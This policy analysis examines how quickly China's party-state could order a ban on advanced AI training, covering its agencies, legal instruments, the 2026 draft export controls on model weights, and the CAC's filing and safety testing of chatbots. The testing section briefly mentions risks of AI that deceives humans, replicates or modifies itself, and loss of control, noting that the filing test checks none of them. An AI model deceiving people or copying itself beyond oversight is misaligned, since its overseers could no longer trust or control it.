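# China's capacity to ban advanced AI development quickly

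## What a ban would have to stop and who in China could order it

China and the United States have the two most influential AI industries in the world, and China's operates under a single ruling party. The Chinese Communist Party directs the government's ministries and regulators and keeps its own committees inside them. The Party and government together are usually called the party-state. A ban on advanced AI would be an order from the party-state for Chinese companies and laboratories to stop building AI models beyond some level. The party-state has given no such order. Whether it could comes up mainly in the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought, and over whether governments could stop its development in time.

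One claim in that debate is that a one-party state can halt AI development faster than a democracy, and it has some obvious support. No opposition party or independent court can block China's leadership, and the government has acted drastically before. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a government that hardly hesitated, between 2020 and 2022, to wreck industries worth tens of billions of dollars, including for-profit tutoring. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, points out that a local regulation is invalid if it contradicts a national one, so Beijing has less of the conflict between state and federal rules that complicates AI policy in the United States.

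Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, expects something different from China. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he warns that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". Both views could be right, since one is about what Beijing can do and the other about what it will do. Even if the leadership issued an order within days, laboratories might take a year to obey it. The claim therefore raises three questions: how fast an order can go out, how fully companies and local officials would obey it, and whether the leadership would give it at all. The tutoring case is relevant to the first two but is a poor guide to the third, since the Party had never staked its national strategy on tutoring.

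### Services, publication and training

An order could have one of three targets. A *service ban* stops companies from offering AI products to the public. A *publication ban* stops developers from releasing a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the finished model) or passing them to others. A *training ban* stops the development of models above some limit, even in a laboratory that keeps its work secret.

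Only a training ban would stop superintelligence, because a model exists before anyone outside the company uses it. If China banned only public AI services, a developer could take its chatbot offline, keep training the successor, and use it in-house, for instance to speed up its own research. The lost sales would hurt some developers more than others. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that depends on its models for income, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other large businesses, and DeepSeek is backed by a hedge fund. A service ban would cost these companies money but would not obviously give them a reason to stop training.

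A publication ban would change more in China than in the United States, since most leading Chinese developers publish their best models' weights for anyone to download. Beijing took a step in this direction on 16 October 2026, when the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export licences for the weights and core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the draft controls are aimed at developers that sell, license or otherwise transfer the technology abroad, and may extend to those that publish weights. They would not cover what is already public. Nothing in ChinaTalk's account suggests that a company would need permission to train a model of any size and keep it in China.

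The draft is still useful for seeing how hard it is to say where a training ban should begin. It has three thresholds, and a model that passes any one of them falls under the controls:

- **10²⁶ FLOP of training.** A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures how much computing a model took. By 20 October 2026 no released Chinese model had reached this level on existing estimates. The largest took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, so a training ban with this limit would leave laboratories free to use about five times the computing of their biggest known runs.
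- **Two trillion parameters.** Four Chinese models exceed this. But the number of parameters is a design choice, and a developer could stay just below the line.
- **A "global leading" level.** This means a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as overall performance or volume of use. It may do for export licences, because by then a model has results to rank. A training ban needs a limit that officials can apply before the run starts, when there is no score to look at.

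### Who decides

A decision as large as a training ban would almost certainly need the approval of the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven-member group led by Xi Jinping at the top of the Party. Party commissions below it set policy for entire fields, while the State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, runs the ministries.

*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* gives the fullest recent map of the bodies that deal with AI, though Sheehan warns that parts of it are informed speculation. Two Party commissions stand out, both chaired by members of the Standing Committee. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Ding Xuexiang chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission, whose office is the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). The CAC and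 MOST look from outside like an ordinary regulator and ministry, but they also staff these commissions, which puts them close to the top leadership. The CAC and the ministries issue almost all of China's AI regulations, with direction and approval from the bodies above them.

The duties below follow Sheehan, with ChinaTalk for export controls. The last column is an inference from those duties.

| Organ | What it controls in AI | Likely part in a training ban |
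|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee | Overall political direction | The decision itself |
| State Council | National plans, including the AI development plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025 | An order that binds every ministry |
| CAC | Binding rules on algorithms and generative AI; registration and testing of models before release | Taking services offline; judging which models are over the limit |
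| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner | Coordination of AI policy; national computing infrastructure | Computing and investment |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI; technical standards, testing and certification | Technical checks on companies |
| MOST | Scientific strategy; money for major national projects | Ending state-funded work; advice on where the limit should lie |
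| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Export controls | Keeping weights and know-how from leaving the country |
| Ministry of Public Security | The law-enforcement side of regulation | Inspections, investigations and arrests |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence; testing for cyber vulnerabilities | Finding secret projects and foreign links |

No single Chinese agency controls everything a training run depends on. The CAC's rules on generative AI apply mainly to products for the public, so a laboratory that releases nothing needs little approval from the CAC. The NDRC is responsible for computing infrastructure and MOST for state research money. The police would deal with engineers who kept working in secret, and MOFCOM would deal with companies that responded by moving their technology abroad.

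Two of these bodies recently acted on the same company. In December 2025 the American company Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up making AI agents that had moved to Singapore. MOFCOM reviewed the sale, the NDRC then led a security review, and the deal was reversed. In ChinaTalk's reading, the October draft would write that outcome into export rules. The case shows that these bodies can act together against a company that has already left the country, but they had only one transaction to reverse. To enforce a training ban, they would have to watch many companies for years.

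It is less clear who would coordinate them. MOST led on AI policy from 2017 and the CAC from 2020. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the leadership gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries. This role was never announced, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how effective it is. None of the duties he lists amounts to a power over training itself.

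Without pressure from the top, the agencies can also be slow. In 2024 some Chinese specialists pressed the government to create an AI safety institute like those of Britain and the United States. The bureaucracy debated this through late summer and autumn, and Sheehan heard that parts of it were competing to control the new body. The result was an association of existing organisations, which appeared in public in February 2025 and is not formally part of the government. This is weak evidence about an emergency, because the Standing Committee would then be pressing for a result and nobody would need to found an institute. But it does suggest that the speed people credit to one-party rule depends on orders from the very top, and that a ban first proposed by one ministry could spend months in argument.

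### The developers and their distance from the frontier

The companies a training ban would have to reach first are in a handful of cities. Beijing has ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot; Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2019 and which makes the GLM series. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are both in Hangzhou, in Zhejiang province. Tencent is in Shenzhen. There are also state-backed laboratories, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Shanghai laboratory also plays a significant part in testing AI, according to Sheehan, so a ban could restrict an institution whose expertise the state would need to enforce it.

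When CAISI tested a Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that the number of Chinese companies at the domestic frontier was increasing. Jernite and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, and found 15 in China and 4 in the United States. The count leaves out developers that keep large models private, so the number able to train at that scale is probably higher. The whole domestic market has more than 1,100 language models, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), but a limit near the frontier would not affect most of them. Officials could call fifteen or twenty developers to one meeting, but checking afterwards what each of them is running would be much more work.

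None of these developers makes the world's most capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Estimates from 2026 mostly fall near that average. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China as a whole six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half.

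The gap may now be growing. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested at the end of November that it could reach nine months. American officials had tightened the rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and American developers had got better at preventing distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

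Other measures suggest a smaller gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, a group in which Chinese developers lead, have been only four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models 3 per cent behind their American rivals, as The Business Times reported. That figure is the difference between 81.1 and 83.4 points on a single benchmark, LiveBench, and when the leading models score this close together, months of progress can amount to a couple of points. Only three of the top fifteen models on the same benchmark were Chinese.

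The lag also looks large in at least one field that worries governments, cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20.

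The lag between American and Chinese models would give China's leaders advance warning for a ban. 80,000 Hours tells its readers to expect whatever worries them about American models today to appear in Chinese models in about six months. If the leadership waited for an American model to do something alarming, it would have perhaps six to nine months before a Chinese laboratory released a model as capable, and less time before the laboratory began training it. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers had no American models to follow.

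In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider what would happen if America slowed down. They separate the capability China develops with its own computing, talent and data from the capability it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A Chinese training ban would cut into both, because a developer that learns from an American model still has to train its own. But some of that training runs in rented data centres elsewhere in Asia, where Chinese inspectors have no authority, so Beijing would have to act through the company in China.

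## Legal routes to a ban and how fast each one works

The legal form of an order to a company determines what officials can do if the company ignores it. Three Chinese statutes divide the powers to create crimes, require licences and impose fines. The Legislation Law sets out who may make each kind of rule, the Administrative Licensing Law sets out who may require permission for an activity, and the Administrative Penalty Law sets out who may punish without going to court.

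| Instrument | Who issues it | How long it takes | What it can create by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party central document | Central Committee, often jointly with the State Council | As long as the leadership allows; no public consultation | No crime, licence or fine; Party discipline for members |
| Law | National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee | Normally 6 to 14 months; a single session in an emergency | Crimes, licences, every kind of penalty |
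| Decision of the NPC Standing Committee | NPC Standing Committee | One session, possibly one day | In principle the same as a law |
| State Council regulation | State Council; the premier signs | Often a year or more | Licences, fines, closure of a business; no crime and no detention |
| State Council decision | State Council | Days, if the leadership agrees | A licence, at least for a time |
| Ministry rule | The CAC or a ministry, often several together | Four to seven months for recent AI rules | Warnings, public criticism and small fines; no licence |
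| Notice or announcement | Any of these agencies | Days | Nothing new, unless a statute has already delegated the power |
| Informal guidance | Officials, in a meeting or by telephone | Hours | Nothing in law |

### The Party and the legislature

A ban would probably begin as a Party document. The Central Committee, or its general office jointly with the State Council's, sends such documents to ministries, provinces and Party committees, and the public sees the text later or not at all. The ban on for-profit tutoring started this way in July 2021. A Party document is not law, so courts can't convict people or agencies fine companies for violating it. But officials and executives who belong to the Party face discipline that can end their careers, and ministries have to write the rules that make the document enforceable.

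The leadership would need the legislature to pass a law to make unauthorised training a crime. Under Article 11 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), only a law can define crimes and their punishments, or set penalties that restrict a person's freedom. The legislature may authorise the State Council to regulate some of the other subjects reserved for law, but it may not delegate these.

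The full NPC meets once a year. Its Standing Committee, which ranks well below the separate Politburo Standing Committee, meets roughly every two months and passes most laws. According to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, a bill normally goes through three sessions over six to fourteen months. Two sessions are enough if the parties concerned largely agree, and one is enough if the bill is narrow and has basic agreement, or if there is an emergency. Amendments analysed in NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) added the emergency exception in March 2023. The Standing Committee can also pass a short statute, called a decision, after a single review.

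On 29 December 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, the Standing Committee issued a decision that made the fraudulent purchase of foreign currency a crime with immediate effect. Since then it has preferred to amend the Criminal Law itself, which is slower. The National People's Congress' *Amendment (XII) to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) passed on 29 December 2023 and took effect on 1 March 2024, two months before anyone could be prosecuted under it. The Legislation Law did not require that delay, and the Standing Committee could omit it to stop a training run already under way.

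### The wildlife decision of February 2020

The fastest recent national ban with the rank of a law took effect the day it was adopted. On 24 February 2020, a month after Wuhan went into lockdown, the Standing Committee banned eating land-based wild animals, including farmed ones, and hunting, trading or transporting them for food. It published no draft and held no consultation.

The legislature's vote took one day, but the whole process took longer. Three agencies had already suspended all trade in wild animals by joint announcement on 26 January, within days of the lockdown. Xi Jinping called for a crackdown on illegal wildlife markets at a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee on 3 February. The legislature's leaders put the draft on the agenda on 17 February, and the vote followed a week later, three weeks after Xi's instruction.

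The decision relied on heavier versions of the penalties already in the Wildlife Protection Law and did not create a new crime either. Hunting and selling unprotected wild-caught land animals for food became a crime only on 1 March 2021, a year and five days after the ban, when the next amendment to the Criminal Law took effect.

An AI ban could follow the same order, with an administrative stop in the first week, a decision within a month and detailed criminal provisions a year later. But the wildlife ban mainly extended an existing system, which included a statute on wild animals, lists of protected species, breeding permits that officials could revoke and a forestry administration with inspectors in the counties. For AI training, legislators would first have to define what they were banning, and no agency has a list of who is doing such training.

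### Acting without the legislature

The State Council can also act alone. Its regulations can require a licence and carry any penalty short of detention, including closing a business. Regulations tend to be slow, but Article 14 of the Administrative Licensing Law lets the State Council create a licensing requirement more quickly, by issuing a decision, where necessary. It must then promptly propose a law or write a regulation, unless the matter is temporary. The Licensing Law also allows licences for activities that directly affect national or public security, which could plausibly include very large training runs.

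The fastest clearly lawful route to a training ban is probably a State Council decision that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a licence. The State Council could then choose an agency to handle applications and have it approve none, which would ban such training even if the decision didn't use the word "ban".

A State Council decision cannot create a crime, but breaching one could fall under an existing crime. Article 225 of the Criminal Law punishes "illegal business operations" that violate state provisions, and Article 96 counts State Council regulations and decisions, but not ministry rules, as state provisions. Prosecutors have used Article 225 against many kinds of unlicensed trade, and it would fit a company that sold access to an unlicensed model. It would be harder to apply to a laboratory that trained a model in secret and sold nothing, because the offence is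 about disrupting the market. A training ban most needs to deter that kind of laboratory.

The CAC and the ministries have much less power. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry rule cannot add to anyone's duties without a basis in a law or an act of the State Council. It also cannot create a licensing requirement. Where no higher law sets a penalty, the Administrative Penalty Law allows a ministry rule to add only warnings, public criticism and fines. In 2021 the State Council capped those fines at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or 200,000 yuan for harm to life, health or financial security. A fine of 100,000 yuan would be very small for a developer with Zhipu's revenue.

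Ministries usually borrow penalties from statutes. The generative AI measures of 2023, for example, refer violations to the Cybersecurity Law and other laws. To penalize training this way, a ministry would need a statute that covers it, and none clearly does. The Data Security Law perhaps comes closest. Its Article 24 lets the government review data processing that may affect national security, with no appeal against the result, and training a model is data processing on an enormous scale. Officials might stretch this article to stop a particular training run, but it would be a weak basis for a standing limit on every developer in the country.

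A ministry can bring a rule into force quickly if necessary. The normal procedure includes about 30 days for public comment and another 30 between publication and entry into force. But a ministry can skip publishing a draft if the matter is secret, and it can make the rule take effect the day it is published if national security requires it.

A notice cannot lawfully create a licence or a penalty, but it can announce how an agency will use its existing powers. Informal guidance has even less standing. An official summons or telephones executives and tells them what the agency expects. The guidance need not be written down, so a company has nothing to challenge and may not know exactly how far the instruction goes.

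The legal form of a ban would probably not matter in the first weeks of an emergency, because no Chinese court would strike down an order that Xi had approved, and the large developers would be unlikely to refuse a direct instruction because it came in the wrong kind of document. The legal form becomes important later, when somebody disobeys. A telephone call to fifteen companies does not give police in a distant city an offence to investigate, give a bank or data-centre operator a reason to cut off a customer, or tell a county official whether a university's experiment falls above or below the limit.

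### How long recent rules took

Published dates give a rough idea of the ordinary pace. The table counts calendar days from the first public draft to entry into force.

| Measure | Instrument | First public draft | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | Ministry rule | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 126 |
| Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots | Ministry rule | 27 December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 200 |
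| Export catalogue: battery technology | Announcement under a statute | 2 January 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 194 |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | Law | 14 September 2022 | 1 January 2026 | 1,205 |
| Wildlife decision | Standing Committee decision | None | 24 February 2020 | 0 |
| Registration of AI technology exports | Announcement under a statute | None | 16 October 2026 | 0 |

Most of the 1,205 days for the Cybersecurity Law went by before the legislature had a bill. The CAC published a draft in September 2022 and a second in March 2025. The Standing Committee took up the bill in September 2025 and passed it on 28 October, after two reviews. The delay occurred inside the bureaucracy, so pressure from the leadership could have removed much of it.

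The two AI rules took four to seven months when there was no emergency, and companies used that time to bargain. The CAC's April 2023 draft was stricter than the final text, which exempts research and development that a company does not offer to the public. A consultation on a training ban would give developers the same chance to bargain, and months to finish large runs before the limit applied. A government that was serious about a ban would therefore probably not publish a draft.

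The Cybersecurity Law amendment also brought AI into that law for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms and building computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not require a licence for training or forbid any kind of model. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, which strengthens rules that rely on the law's penalties.

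### The missing AI law

A general AI law would be the natural place for a power over AI training, but China does not appear to have such a law or to be close to passing one. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans listed a draft AI law for submission to the NPC Standing Committee. The State Council dropped the draft from its 2025 plan, which refers only to advancing legislation for the healthy development of AI. Regulators have continued to write separate rules for specific problems, such as companion chatbots.

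In August 2023 scholars led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law with a "negative list" of risky AI. Anyone who wanted to develop or provide something on the list would have needed a permit first, while work outside the list would have required only registration. The proposal has no official standing, but officials in a hurry could use it as a starting text for requiring permits before development rather than before release.

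Without an AI law in place, a bill started from scratch would take six to fourteen months at the normal pace. The lack of an AI law would therefore mainly hinder a planned, durable ban. In an emergency, a Standing Committee decision would be enough.

### Announcement 48

The draft export controls of October 2026 show what a ministry can do with powers it already has by statute. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces the official text, Announcement 48 of MOFCOM and MOST. The announcement proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, and 23 of them concern AI. Exporters need a licence for a restricted technology and cannot export a prohibited one.

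MOFCOM explained its legal basis in a Q&A printed in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law allows the ministry, together with other departments, to draw up, adjust and publish the catalogue. MOFCOM and MOST have done so several times since 2001. They could therefore bring large models under control by adding them to the catalogue, without a new law or regulation.

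*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm JT&N, counts six prohibited and 17 restricted AI technologies in the draft catalogue and sorts them by the data behind a model, the sensitivity of its use and its capability. The prohibited group includes models trained on "core data" (the state's most sensitive category) and provided as services, as well as high-performance agents for defence or core government systems. Models trained on "important data", one level down, require a licence unless such data form no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material and the developer meets further safety conditions.

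Frontier models are in the restricted group. According to ChinaTalk, the entry covers a model's weights, important checkpoints (states saved during training), source code, architecture, and techniques for training and running the model more efficiently. The entry applies to any model that passes at least one of the draft's three thresholds, for computing, parameters or global rank.

No released Chinese model reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, but four exceed two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Z.ai, the delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi each have a model near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed two trillion. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models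 of five to ten trillion parameters.

The two numbers give such different results because of how Chinese developers build their models. Most use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on any given piece of text. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at

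C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. With 95 billion active parameters, the model would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after about 175 trillion tokens. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about seven trillion tokens would be enough. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. A developer can therefore train a very large model on ordinary amounts of text and stay well below the computing threshold, and this is presumably one reason for the ministries to include a parameter count.

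It is unclear how many models the top-ten threshold covers, because the draft refers to rankings by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations without naming any. Since volume of use counts, a cheap, popular model could qualify without being especially capable. The law firm Akin notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the ranking applies at the time of export, so a model could need a licence at release but not a year later, after ten others had overtaken it.

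### The registration duty and what followed

The catalogue is still a proposal, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect on the day of publication. Until the final version comes into force, anyone who wants to export a listed technology must first register with MOFCOM. This applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case MOFCOM specifies. Exporters must also register transfers they had begun but not completed by 16 October.

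ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with an interim duty of this kind. JT&N stresses that exporters must register the recipient, the technology, its use and its expected value, but do not need a licence yet. MOFCOM leaves exporters to judge whether their technology is on the list. In effect, the ministry is collecting information about who sends what abroad before it decides what to license.

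This example is somewhat encouraging about the speed of a ban, because a ministry imposed a new duty on an entire industry overnight. But the announcement had taken some preparation. MOFCOM says that it and MOST first organised extensive assessments by research institutes and industry bodies and listened to the main companies. If officials prepared a training ban in the same way, developers would know about it well in advance.

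The comment period ended on 15 November. Two days later, the state-run Global Times called the revision routine and defended it against foreign criticism in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), but gave no date for the final text. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the revision as a proposal, though the law firm may have written the article while the consultation was open. The battery revision took effect 194 days after the draft was published, and an earlier revision on rare-earth technology took almost a year, from December 2022 to December 2023. At those speeds, the AI entries would take effect between late April and October 2027.

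Some developers have already changed what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Bloomberg) that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. If the draft caused these decisions, a proposal alone changed the behaviour of three leading developers within about a month.

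The link is plausible but not certain. Z.ai was already carrying out security reviews in August, two months before the draft, and American developers had been restricting their most capable cyber models since before then. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for withholding its best model. The companies only weakened one dangerous capability or withheld one set of weights, and nobody reports that any of them trained less.

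### From export control to training ban

The draft's legal basis is a law on foreign trade, so it does not restrict training. MOFCOM's controls apply only when a restricted technology leaves China. A laboratory in Hangzhou that kept a model far above the thresholds on its own servers could even sell the model's services to foreigners without a licence. Akin reports that the controls cover installing the model on infrastructure abroad but not access through an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model).

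The draft is also weak as a publication ban, at least in its present form. MOFCOM promises simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for developers that publish restricted technology. The Global Times describes these as "immediate approval upon filing". But once a licensing system existed, MOFCOM could stop granting licences automatically if the leadership later wanted to prevent Chinese developers from publishing their largest models. That would be much quicker than setting up a system from nothing.

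The same is true of training in foreign data centres. A company that trains in Malaysia usually has to send source code, model designs or checkpoints out of China, and the draft list covers these for models above the thresholds. The ministries propose easy licensing for Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad and for joint research with foreign resources, so most such projects would probably go ahead. But if Beijing banned large training runs at home, refusing these licences could keep developers from moving the runs abroad. The licences give officials a more direct way to restrict that training than any other instrument in the hierarchy.

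A training ban could copy some of the draft's definitions. Developers choose the number of parameters before a run begins and can estimate the computation from the formula above, so officials could apply both thresholds to a planned run. According to ChinaTalk, the number 10²⁶ also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, in an American export rule that Washington withdrew in 2025 and in California's law SB 53. MOFCOM says it consulted international practice when it wrote the additions. A shared unit would help if China and the United States ever wanted matching limits.

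The draft also has an entry that relates more directly to training than the thresholds for models do. It covers technology for connecting and managing clusters of more than 10,000 AI accelerators, the specialised chips used for training. A ban could require licences for clusters above a similar size, which are easier to find than a training run because their chips fill a building.

The thresholds for computing and parameters would also need more precise rules. Officials would have to say whether to count reinforcement learning after the main training run, computing used to generate artificial training text, and computing used to train an older model whose weights the developer reuses. Otherwise a company could divide one large project into several that each stay below the limit. A developer facing a ban would have much more reason to cheat on these points than an exporter does while licences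 are easy to get.

Drafting would not delay an emergency order for long. The State Council could announce a licence requirement within days, using the existing thresholds in Announcement 48, and the NPC Standing Committee could add a decision about three weeks later if it matched its pace of February 2020. Detailed rules on counting and inspection would take longer, perhaps the four to seven months that the CAC needed for its recent AI rules. Until those rules existed, officials would depend largely on what developers told them about their training runs.

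## Filing, testing and ethics review of AI models

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has kept a registry of algorithms since 2022 and has tested chatbots before their public release since 2023. It can keep a product off the market by withholding a filing number, and large developers know the procedure well. Whether the same system could stop training depends on what the CAC asks developers and how early in a model's development it asks.

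### From finished model to filing number

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define this phrase, but in practice it covers every AI service open to the public in China, including image generators and APIs, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

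The start-up begins by completing the *algorithm filing* online. It uploads its business licence, the identity documents of its legal representative and of the employee responsible for the algorithm, and proof that this employee works there. It describes how the algorithm works and what the product does, including the number of monthly users and the steps a user takes to reach each function, and attaches a self-assessment of the algorithm's security. The CAC has separate templates for seven kinds of algorithm, two of them for generative AI. It has 30 working days to decide once the papers are complete, under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which Article 17 applies to chatbots.

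The *model filing* is harder. The start-up adds its user agreement, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It then deals in person with the provincial office of the CAC, which tests the chatbot and can ask for changes several times. If satisfied, the office sends the file to the central CAC in Beijing for a final review. Pi and colleagues note that these consultations and tests have no explicit basis in law. They usually take several months, but the 2023 measures set no deadline, so officials can delay a product they dislike for as long as they keep asking questions.

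If the central CAC approves the service, it publishes a filing number and little more than the company's name, the product's name and the product's purpose. The start-up must report any change to its algorithm filing within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty if it closes the service.

A second company that builds a product on the start-up's model needs only an *application registration* with the local CAC office, because the underlying model has already passed. In a ban, the CAC could withdraw the filing of one widely used model, which would also remove the basis for every product registration that relies on it.

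### The test

The start-up has to test its own chatbot before the CAC does. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gave the first detailed instructions in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but according to Pi and colleagues it is now the benchmark for model filings.

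Both versions have the same pass marks. The company writes its own question banks and tests the chatbot on samples from them. The banks contain at least 2,000 questions to test the chatbot's answers, 500 that it should refuse and 500 that it should answer.

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
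| The chatbot's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The chatbot's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields like medicine. The company needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others.

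The limit on refusals stops a chatbot from passing by declining to discuss China at all. The company also has to ask it harmless questions about Chinese history, culture, ethnic groups and the political system, and the chatbot can refuse no more than 15 out of 300.

The test assesses what a chatbot says, and the score is a very poor measure of the model's capability. A developer could include a question about writing malware, since one of the 31 risks is "other content prohibited by laws", but no rule requires it. The test does not measure whether a model can break into a network or carry out research on its own. A model ten times as capable as any in China could pass, and might do so more easily than a weak model, because it would be better at recognising which questions to refuse.

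The 2024 document advised companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test or pass mark to this advice. The 2025 standard drops the chapter that contained the advice, and its list of risks includes none of these more extreme dangers. The leadership may still be concerned about them, since a separate AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control, but a company can pass the filing test without considering them.

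Another clause from 2024 would have been useful for a training ban. It required companies to assess the supply-chain security of the chips, software and computing power they used to train and run their models. These assessments could also have given regulators an idea of each developer's hardware. The 2025 requirements omit this clause, but they still require companies to keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve users, so an assessor has to look at the training system at least briefly.

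Companies also have a strong influence on the test. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Under the 2024 version, a company that assesses itself needs signatures from its legal representative and the heads of the safety and legal assessments, which gives the state up to three named people to hold responsible. But the English translation's editors, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the new standard when companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

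### What the registry tells the state

The CAC counted 302 generative AI services that had completed a model filing by the end of 2024, 748 by the end of 2025, 796 in February 2026 and 988 in June. It approved about 37 services a month in 2025 and nearly 50 a month between February and June 2026. This is a respectable pace for a process that involves hands-on testing, and it means that hundreds of companies have already dealt with the CAC's examiners. The number of filings is not a count of newly trained frontier models, because many of these companies presumably adapted an open model trained by someone else.

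The algorithm registry is much larger. Pi and colleagues compared it with the British government's register of algorithms, using both countries' official rules, guidance and forms and counting the published entries. The Chinese registry has no searchable database, so they compiled the lists that the CAC periodically releases as Word documents. They found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. About 67 per cent were generative AI services, and another 20 per cent supplied generative AI to other companies.

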